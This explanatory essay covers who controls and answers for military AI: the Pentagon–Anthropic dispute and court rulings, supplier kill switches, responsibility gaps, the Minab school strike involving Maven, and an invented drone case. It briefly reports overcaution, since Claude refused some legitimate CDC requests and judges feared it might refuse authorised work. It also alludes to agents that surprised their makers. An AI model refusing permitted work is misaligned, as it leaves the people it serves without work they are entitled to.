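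The Pentagon's case was mainly about authority. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", but said that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, later declared that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the company's limits. If he remembered that correctly, his alarm is understandable, because commanders would not want to have to call a supplier during an attack.

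Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. The record doesn't show what worried the executive, or that the company tried to stop anything. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Together, the threats treated the company as both essential and a danger to national security. At 3:47 p.m. that day, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the label and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company.

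In his written justification, a four-page memo dated 2 March, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war, leaving the Pentagon with "a black box controlled by a hostile party". On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### What the courts decided

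Hegseth had used two laws, and Anthropic challenged them in two courts.

| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Ruling | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026, by two votes to one |
| Who can be a supply chain risk under the law | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Was the designation lawful? | No | Yes |
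| Was it retaliation for the company's speech? | Yes | No |

The California court found that the government had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic and had no good reason to think that the company would sabotage its own model. By then government lawyers had stopped relying on the claim of a back door and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. They argued instead that the government could no longer trust the company. The court allowed the Pentagon to choose another supplier but did not allow it to punish Anthropic.

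The majority in Washington did not need to find that Anthropic meant any harm, because the statute covers what a supplier does to a product, whatever the motive. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the judges treated training restrictions into Claude as a way to "manipulate" the product. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas as writing that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work it considered authorised. The judges also saw "no reason to doubt" the company's "noble intentions". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she did not think the law covered a contractor that enforced its restrictions honestly and openly.

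The Pentagon can therefore continue removing Claude and can bar contractors from using it in defence work. In an April order, quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the same court had weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judges managing the military's AI supply during a war. That is a reasonable worry for a court, but it has little bearing on whether Claude was ready for the two uses in dispute, which neither court had to decide.

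CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* reports that Anthropic asked the full court in October to reconsider the ruling, arguing that it turns a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that covers every government contractor. The administration opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of wide importance, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

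### A contract term, a refusal and a switch

Both sides argued about a "veto", but a supplier can limit a system in very different ways.

| Limit | How it works | Can the supplier stop a system in use? |
|---|---|---|
| Contract term | The customer promises not to use the model for certain tasks | No, it can only complain, sue or end the contract |
| Trained refusal | The model declines certain requests | No, but the model may decline a request when a user needs it |
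| Remote switch | The supplier cuts off access or changes the model | Yes, perhaps for every unit at once |

According to the evidence in the California case, once the Pentagon or a contractor had installed Claude, Anthropic could not alter it, shut it down or see what users typed. A new version had to replace the old one completely, after the Pentagon and its cloud providers had tested it. The two limits in dispute were contract terms that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce.

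Trained refusals are harder to classify. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the U.S. Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. Nobody suspected sabotage, but an officer would be furious if the same thing happened during an operation. The Pentagon can test each version for refusals before installing it, and should probably find the common ones. But it could easily miss a refusal that occurs once in 10,000 requests, so the D.C. judges' worry had some basis.

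NSPM-11, which Trump signed three months after the dispute began, tells agencies to make sure that no company "possesses the capability to prevent use of, disable or degrade" a system the forces depend on. This prohibits the ability itself, so a company's promise never to use it would not be enough. Anthropic's contract terms gave it no such ability. An agency might, however, interpret a refusal trained into a model as preventing use.

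In the same sentence, the words "without Federal Government knowledge and approval" come straight after "materially modify", and they may apply only to modifying a system or to the whole list. Nguyen reads them as also covering disabling and degrading, which would let an agency knowingly accept a supplier's off switch for a trial. He thinks the rule settles who controls a deployed system but not who decides what the system may lawfully do.

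There are good reasons not to let a supplier control a shutdown switch in wartime. In September 2022 Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to turn on Starlink, his company's satellite internet service, near Crimea for an attack on Russian ships. He said he did not want SpaceX to be complicit in a major escalation. He may have been right about the danger, but no Ukrainian or American voter had chosen him to make that decision. An enemy could also steal the switch, or an employee could press it by mistake.

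However, a supplier that can't monitor a system or shut it down can do very little with what it knows. Suppose OpenAI had supplied a classified military network with a model from the family behind the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI stopped running that family on its own computers in July, but the military copy would have kept running until someone in the military turned it off.

The contract could require the supplier to warn a named officer within, say, 24 hours of finding a dangerous flaw in a related model. The officer would then have to suspend the affected function or give a signed reason for keeping it on. While the model is being trained on the supplier's own computers, the supplier needs to be able to shut it down, since no forces depend on it yet.

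A duty to warn works only if suppliers think it is safe to report bad news. Anthropic says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. The D.C. judges did not regard the blacklisting as punishment for speaking out, but executives at other companies may still see it that way. They might describe the next flaw more mildly, or wait to report it until they are certain.

### Where the views part

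The disagreement over who should be able to stop a project is partly about whose knowledge matters most. A commander is best placed to judge a danger that depends on the battle, such as leaving an air base without its gun. A supplier or an outside engineer is more likely to spot a fault that is the same in every copy of a model. Congress usually knows only what others tell it. But the person who knows most about a fault does not have to make the decision, because they can warn the person who does.

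The president and Congress both get their legitimacy from voters, so deciding who sets the limits on "lawful" use is mainly up to them. A company may refuse to sell a product it thinks is unfit for a task, but that doesn't give it the right to run a war. An independent authority has only the legitimacy that a law or a minister gives it. SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety program, has lasted since 1963 without outsiders running it, probably because submarine crews want it to exist.

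The deepest disagreement is about who bears the harm from a wrong halt. In the earlier calculation, stopping the fuel agent made sense when the chance of a real failure was above 2%. If an outside engineer bears only a tenth of the harm from stopping, because his own unit doesn't need the fuel, he will want to stop at 0.2%. A programme manager who bears all the harm from a delay but only a tenth of the harm from a failure will wait until the chance reaches 20%. They can agree on every fact in the log and still set thresholds that differ by a factor of 100.

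Before a system is fielded, halting it by mistake mostly wastes time and money, so it seems right to let an independent body refuse approval even if it is sometimes too cautious. If a rival's progress makes delay too dangerous, a senior official could overrule that body in writing. In combat, a mistaken halt can kill people within the hour, so the commander should normally decide.

The hardest case is when the supplier finds a serious flaw in the middle of a war, in a system that units already rely on. The supplier knows most about the flaw, and soldiers and civilians will be harmed if the system is wrongly kept in use or wrongly withdrawn. The commander should still decide whether to keep using it, but only after hearing the warning from the people who found the flaw, unedited by the programme manager.

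## Who answers after control has failed

A commander who hears a supplier's warning and keeps the system running may later have to explain that choice to the families of the dead, her superiors, a court and Congress, each of whom will want something different from her.

Moral blame is the judgement that someone did wrong and deserves reproach, and anyone can make it without a trial. Military discipline is the power of superiors to punish people in uniform, with anything from a letter of reprimand to a court martial. Legal liability means a court can imprison a person, or order a person, company or government to pay. Political accountability means officeholders have to explain what went wrong under them and may lose their posts, even if they made no mistake.

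One kind of responsibility can exist without the others. Lord Carrington, Britain's foreign secretary, resigned in April 1982 after Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands, although an official inquiry later declined to blame the government for the invasion. After the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the United States paid the victims' families, but no officer ended up with even a letter of censure.

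| | Moral blame | Military discipline | Legal liability | Political accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Yes, for what they knew or should have checked | Yes | Yes, mainly criminal | No |
| Commander | Yes | Yes | Yes, including for some crimes by subordinates | Little, though Congress can question them |
| Official who accepted the risk | Yes | Only if in uniform | Rarely | Mostly through the minister |
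| Minister or defense secretary | Yes | No | Rarely | Yes |
| Supplier | Its staff can; philosophers disagree about companies | No | Yes, but with strong defences | Little, though it can lose contracts |
| State | Philosophers disagree | No | Yes, under international law | The government can lose an election |

The table omits the AI system because nobody can reprimand it or make it pay compensation. Switching it off protects people but doesn't punish anyone.

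### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn would cause some harms for which nobody could fairly answer. He called this the responsibility gap. Robert Sparrow applied similar reasoning to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). Their combined argument goes roughly like this:

1. An army may use a weapon only if somebody can be responsible for the deaths it causes.
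2. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if they could foresee and control it well enough.
3. A machine that learns, or chooses its own targets, may do things that neither its designers nor its commander could foresee or control.
4. The machine can't be responsible either.
5. Such a machine could therefore kill people without anybody being responsible.
6. Armies should therefore not use it.

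The first premise is Sparrow's. He thinks that killing people, even enemies, without anyone answering for it treats their lives as worthless. The premise may be too strong, though. If a shell hits a house because of a flaw that no inspector could have found, few people would conclude that armies must give up artillery.

Matthias relies mainly on the second and third premises. The maker of an ordinary machine can in principle know every rule it follows, and is therefore responsible for its defects. Once a machine changes its own rules through experience, its maker no longer knows them. This argument fits today's models imperfectly, because most stop learning when training ends and testers can examine the same version that units will use. But a model can still surprise its makers in a new situation, as OpenAI's agents showed.

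For the fourth premise, Sparrow argues that punishment makes sense only for something that can suffer. He compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for adults to fully control them but are too young to be fully responsible.

Someone who accepts the first five steps could still reject the sixth. If an autonomous weapon killed ten civilians where human crews would have killed a hundred, villagers in its path might prefer it despite the responsibility gap. Sparrow would have to say that having someone to hold responsible is worth the extra deaths, or doubt that the weapon could ever be that accurate.

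### Blaming the person who fielded it

A common reply is that looking at an earlier decision closes the gap. Someone who lets a tiger loose in a park can't foresee whom it will bite, but is still to blame for the bite. An official who knowingly fields an unpredictable system is likewise responsible for that choice, and for harm of the kind that made the system dangerous to field.

Sparrow considers a version of this reply in which commanders accept the risk of a stray attack, as they do with artillery. He objects that a shell goes roughly where its crew aimed it, while an autonomous weapon picks its own target. He concludes that blaming the commander becomes less fair as the weapon becomes more independent. This seems to miss the point of the reply, which is that the commander answers for her own decision to let the machine choose.

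The reply does depend on a named person having made the decision. The fuel-convoy project had no such person, because the evidence was spread among several people, none of whom ever had to make the decision. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands.

That person must also have known about the danger. Knowing only that AI can be unpredictable is a weak ground for blame, because everybody knows that, but knowing that the system has fired on friendly aircraft in tests is a strong one. Someone who avoids reading the test results to stay ignorant deserves as much blame as someone who reads them. But if careful people looked for the danger and could not have found it, part of the responsibility gap remains.

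The person also needs a real option to stop. An officer whose unit can no longer plan or defend itself without the system hardly has one, so more of the responsibility belongs to whoever removed the alternatives.

It is harder to decide how much blame an official deserves for choosing to field a system. Suppose two officials field the same model of drone on the same evidence, and only one of the drones kills a family. If the officials are responsible for taking the risk, both did equally wrong, but investigators will question only one of them. An army that applied this standard consistently would also have to discipline people who took unjustified risks that caused no harm.

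Organisations can create much of the responsibility gap themselves by leaving decisions unsigned. They may then blame the operator, who is easy to identify because her name is in the log. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such an operator a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame when a system she barely controlled fails.

### What a commander has to know

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander can be guilty of her subordinates' crimes if she failed to prevent or punish them. The doctrine's most famous defendant is General Tomoyuki Yamashita, whose troops killed thousands of civilians in the Philippines near the end of the Second World War. He argued that he had lost control of his forces because American attacks had cut him off from many of his units. A US military commission sentenced him to death anyway, and the Supreme Court declined to intervene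 in 1946.

Later law has been clearer that the commander's knowledge matters, but courts and treaties define it differently:

- The judge in the 1971 court martial of Captain Ernest Medina, whose company had carried out the My Lai massacre in Vietnam, told the panel that it needed proof of actual knowledge. It acquitted him.
- Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) also covers commanders who had information that should have enabled them to reach the right conclusion.
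- The statute of the International Criminal Court covers military commanders who "should have known" in the circumstances.

The United States has joined neither treaty, although Congress applies a "should have known" test to the foreign defendants it sends before military commissions.

The choice of test could decide the case of a commander who had not opened a warning in her inbox, because she had the information but did not actually know it.

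Command responsibility is also hard to apply to AI for a more basic reason, which is that it requires a subordinate to have committed a crime. A drone is not a subordinate in the legal sense, and it can't have the intent that a crime requires. Prosecutors would therefore have to build a case on the commander's own conduct, for example by showing that she meant to hit civilians or, in some courts, that she knowingly took a serious risk. An honest and reasonable mistake about a target is not a war crime.

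### When the state answers

A state can be responsible even if no one identifies the person at fault. Under the Hague Convention of 1907, a state is responsible for all acts of its armed forces, and the UN's International Law Commission concluded in 2001 that this includes acts that exceed their orders. A claimant would still have to show that the state broke a rule, for instance by not taking feasible precautions before an attack. But if a reviewer knew about a fault and the commander didn't, the state would struggle to plead ignorance, because both work for it.

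This closes much of the gap for compensation, but only if a court can hear the claim. Iran took the United States to the International Court of Justice over Flight 655 and dropped the case as part of the 1996 settlement. The United States has since withdrawn from a friendship treaty that Iran had used to sue it there.

American courts offer foreign victims even less. The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 lets people sue the government for its employees' negligence, but not for harm that occurs abroad or results from wartime combat.

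#### Feres and Boyle

American soldiers face a separate barrier. In *Feres v. United States* (1950), the Supreme Court ruled that the government is not liable under the Federal Tort Claims Act for soldiers' injuries "incident to service". The ruling decided three claims, including one from the widow of Rudolph Feres, who died in a barracks fire that she blamed on an unsafe heating system, and one from a soldier who found out that an army surgeon had left a towel inside him.

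If the fuel agent strands a battalion and soldiers die, their families can't sue the army, however careless it was, but they would receive military death benefits. In 2019 Congress allowed service members to claim compensation for medical malpractice, but through the Pentagon, not the courts.

The families might think of suing the supplier. *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) concerned David Boyle, a Marine helicopter co-pilot who drowned after a crash off Virginia. His father argued that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. By five votes to four, the Supreme Court held that a military supplier is not liable for a design defect if:

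- the government approved reasonably precise specifications
- the equipment conformed to them
- the supplier warned the government of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

Nobody can specify everything a language model might do as precisely as an engineer can specify a hatch. A supplier that sells the Pentagon much the same model it sells the public might therefore fail *Boyle*'s first condition. It would have a stronger defence for software it built around the model to the Pentagon's own design. American courts don't appear to have settled how *Boyle* applies to such models.

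The third condition gives suppliers a good reason to report dangers they might otherwise keep quiet about, which is why the court included it. But it covers only dangers the supplier actually knew about, so a company that tests less has less to disclose.

A supplier sued over deaths in combat may not need the *Boyle* defence. In 1992 a federal appeals court rejected claims by relatives of Flight 655's victims against the government and the makers of the cruiser's air defence system, because the deaths arose from combat. Courts have since disagreed about how far this reasoning protects contractors from liability for their own mistakes.

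### Why safety investigators don't assign blame

Suppose the duty officer ignored an alert from the fuel agent because the agent had sent forty false ones that week. If she thinks admitting this could end her career, she may say that she never saw the alert. Investigators would then look for a fault in her screen while officers in other units kept ignoring the same alert.

After a serious crash, the US Air Force therefore normally runs two investigations. A safety board can promise witnesses confidentiality, and the air force may use statements made under that promise only to prevent accidents. A separate accident board gathers its own evidence for the public, the courts and any disciplinary action. Both boards receive the wreckage and flight data, but the safety board does not share the confidential statements. In 1984 the Supreme Court upheld the air force's refusal to release such statements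 to an aircraft supplier facing a lawsuit.

Promising witnesses confidentiality means that bereaved families may never see the frankest testimony, and an organisation could hide embarrassing material by labelling it confidential. The promise should therefore cover what witnesses say but not the operating record, and it shouldn't protect anyone who lies to the board or destroys evidence.

Military AI probably needs the same arrangement, extended to the supplier's engineers. They may be the only people who can explain a model's behaviour, but their employer's lawyers will tell them to say as little as possible. There is no obvious reason to limit these investigations to crashes. A near miss like the report about the Chinese ship would be a good subject, because nobody died and most of the witnesses can presumably still be interviewed.

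### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Iranian state media reported 168 deaths, and Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* notes there has been no final count.

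People approved the target at Minab and launched the missiles, and as far as is publicly known, nobody lost control of an AI system. But AI was part of the process that selected the school, so the case is the best available test of who answers when something goes terribly wrong.

#### What investigators have found

Reuters reported on 5 March that an initial military inquiry had found American forces likely responsible for the strike on an Iranian school (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Later that month Hegseth announced a full investigation under a general from outside Central Command, which had carried out the strike. He promised to share the truth "when we have it" (Fox News, 2026, *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*). This is a command investigation, not a safety investigation, so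 witnesses can't assume their answers will stay out of a disciplinary case.

The Pentagon has not published the result of the investigation, but officials involved in it described the result to reporters. The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound. By 2017 walls separated the two, and a satellite image from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings. An analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The site was therefore entered in Maven as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day.

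The officials also blamed the administration's haste to deliver an overwhelming first strike. They pointed to Hegseth's cuts to the teams that work to prevent civilian harm, which left Central Command with one specialist instead of ten. No specialist from these teams reviewed the school, although such reviews had become routine. It is unclear whether a review would have caught the mistake.

In September, a UN fact-finding mission went further and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, and that American forces had relied on poorly verified intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was there. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* quotes the mission's conclusion that American forces were "aware of a substantial risk" of hitting a civilian object and acted recklessly. "Reasonable grounds" is a much lower standard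 than a criminal conviction requires, and courts disagree about whether recklessness is enough for this crime. The report isn't legally binding, and the White House and the State Department rejected it.

#### What AI did and didn't do

According to the officials, some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Maven had cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. People familiar with its contracts told the Los Angeles Times that the government is mainly responsible for the data, but that users often come to expect more of such tools than the contracts promise.

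After the strike, Palantir added a function that looks for reasons to disqualify a target, and one person familiar with the work said it had already caught some anomalies. Such a function might have saved the school, but its absence does not show that Maven malfunctioned. People with an outdated file could have made the same mistake without AI, much as they did when they bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The public still does not know how Maven ranked the school, what the reviewers saw, or how long they looked.

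This account depends on unnamed officials. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* gives the same causes but attributes them to a Bloomberg News investigation. The wording is so close that the two articles are probably not independent.

Minab is a poor example of the responsibility gap that Matthias and Sparrow described. Wood and colleagues distinguish decision-support software, which armies have used since the 1970s, from weapons that select their own targets. With decision support, a person still makes the choice, and the risk of old database entries was easy to foresee. But the case does illustrate the problem of many hands. An analyst used the wrong system, others failed to update the database, planners trusted Maven, senior officials demanded speed, and Hegseth cut the staff who might have checked. The reply that people are responsible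 if they knowingly field a dangerous system works only if somebody establishes which of these people knew enough and could have acted.

#### Who has been held to account

Nobody has publicly answered for the airstrike on the Iranian school so far. The United States has not accepted responsibility, and President Trump told Fox News in July that he didn't think anyone would ever be able to say what happened. No disciplinary action appears to have been announced. Asked about compensation in October, Jeremy Scahill of Drop Site News said there had been none (WBOI, *New report details airstrike on Iranian school*, 2026).

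The Pentagon published its findings faster after an American aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in October 2015 and killed 42 people. Within seven months, the military had released a redacted report and disciplined 16 people, though it charged none of them with a crime. Nine months after the Minab strike, it had still not published a report. Officials said that the investigation had been nearly complete for months, but Hegseth's advisers told Pentagon staff that the report would not come out before the November elections. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, citing CNN, reports that the military also delayed a separate intelligence review.

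In June senators sought to block Hegseth's travel money until he handed over the report, according to Associated Press' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026). The House defence bill would require the Pentagon to submit the report to the armed services committee within 30 days of completion. The Pentagon could still delay, because the 30 days wouldn't start until it said the investigation was finished, and in October it was still describing the investigation as "ongoing".

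On 10 November the House voted 211 to 204 to send articles of impeachment against Hegseth to a committee (Kime, 2026, *House Republicans sidestep effort to impeach Hegseth*). The articles blame him for the deaths at Minab and the cuts to the civilian-harm teams, among other things. Democrats will be able to impeach him once they control the House in January. But removing him takes a two-thirds majority in the Senate, where they will hold 56 seats, according to Mother Jones' *Hegseth will probably be impeached next year* (2026). Even if every Democrat voted to convict, they would need 11 Republicans. A vote on all the charges together would also reveal little about what anyone knew about the school.

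### A waiver, an unread warning and a checklist

In this invented case, the US Navy wants an armed drone that patrols a strait abroad and attacks hostile speedboats by itself. The deputy defense secretary waives the senior review because the need is urgent. According to the memo he signs, nobody has tested the drone near fishing boats at night, and the estimated chance of a mistaken attack is 1% each month. He sets no limit on night patrols.

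In the fifth week the supplier updates the software. A reviewer reads the next 40 night-time target selections, about a month's worth, and finds that two were fishing boats. Operators cancelled both attacks. She emails the commander's staff to recommend patrolling only by day, but the email goes to a shared inbox and nobody opens it. Four nights later the drone selects another fishing boat. The operator has eight seconds to cancel the attack, and his checklist allows this only if the boat is sending a friendly signal. It isn't, so he lets the attack proceed, and five fishermen die.

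The drone had permission to attack only hostile boats, and nobody stopped it in time, so control failed for that attack.

| | Moral blame | Discipline | Legal liability | Political accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Little | Unlikely | Very unlikely | None |
| Commander | Considerable, if she left the inbox unattended | Likely, for neglect of duty | Doubtful | Little |
| Deputy secretary | Some, for the risk he accepted | None, as he is a civilian | Very unlikely | He could lose his post |
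| Defense secretary | Depends on what he knew | None | Very unlikely | He answers to Congress |
| Supplier | Depends on what its staff knew about the update | None | Depends on who can sue | It could lose the contract |
| State | Disputed | None | It probably owes compensation | The government answers to voters |

The operator had eight seconds and a checklist that did not cover fishing boats, so whoever wrote the checklist has more to explain than he does, even though his log entry makes him the easiest person to blame. The operator would deserve more blame if he had recognised the boat and followed the procedure anyway.

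The deputy secretary meets all the requirements of the reply to the responsibility gap. He signed the waiver, the memo told him about the danger, and he could have limited the drone to daylight. However, he accepted a risk of 1% a month. If two selections in 40 are wrong and operators miss one wrong selection in ten, the chance of a mistaken attack is 0.5% per selection. Over 40 selections in a month it is

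1 − (1 − 0.005)⁴⁰ ≈ 18%

Two mistakes are a small sample, so the true figure could be much lower or higher. But no official had accepted a risk close to 18%. The deputy secretary is responsible for the original risk and for a waiver that let updates go ahead without another review. Whoever approved the update and whoever should have read the email are mainly responsible for the increase.

The unread email probably protects the commander in a criminal court. She had no actual knowledge of its contents, and although it was in her staff's inbox, no subordinate had committed a crime for which she could be held responsible. A disciplinary case would be much simpler, because American military law punishes neglect of duty even when it is not deliberate. Discipline also seems the right way to deal with the matter, because if the navy punished commanders only for what they knew, commanders would be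 safer leaving warnings unopened.

If the email had reached her and she had kept the night patrols going, she would have had the knowledge and authority to stop them, and several nights in which to do it. Prosecutors might then argue that she was reckless. She might answer, perhaps correctly, that the hostile boats attacked mostly at night and that stopping the patrols would have cost sailors' lives. Her defence would be far stronger if she had recorded that reasoning at the time.

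The reviewer found the fault and recommended the right fix, but she had no power to stop the drone. She did not telephone when nobody replied, though her procedure may not have required it, and she may have had 30 other messages to send that week. She bears at most a little of the moral blame, unless she understood how urgent the danger was and decided not to make a fuss.

The fishermen's families could not sue the navy in an American court, because the deaths occurred abroad. Their own government could demand compensation, and the email would be strong evidence that the United States had failed to take a feasible precaution. If the boat had been carrying American sailors, *Feres* would stop their families from suing the navy. They could still try to sue the supplier, which would argue that the deaths arose from combat. If that argument failed, the case would depend partly on whether the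 supplier had told the navy everything it knew about the update.
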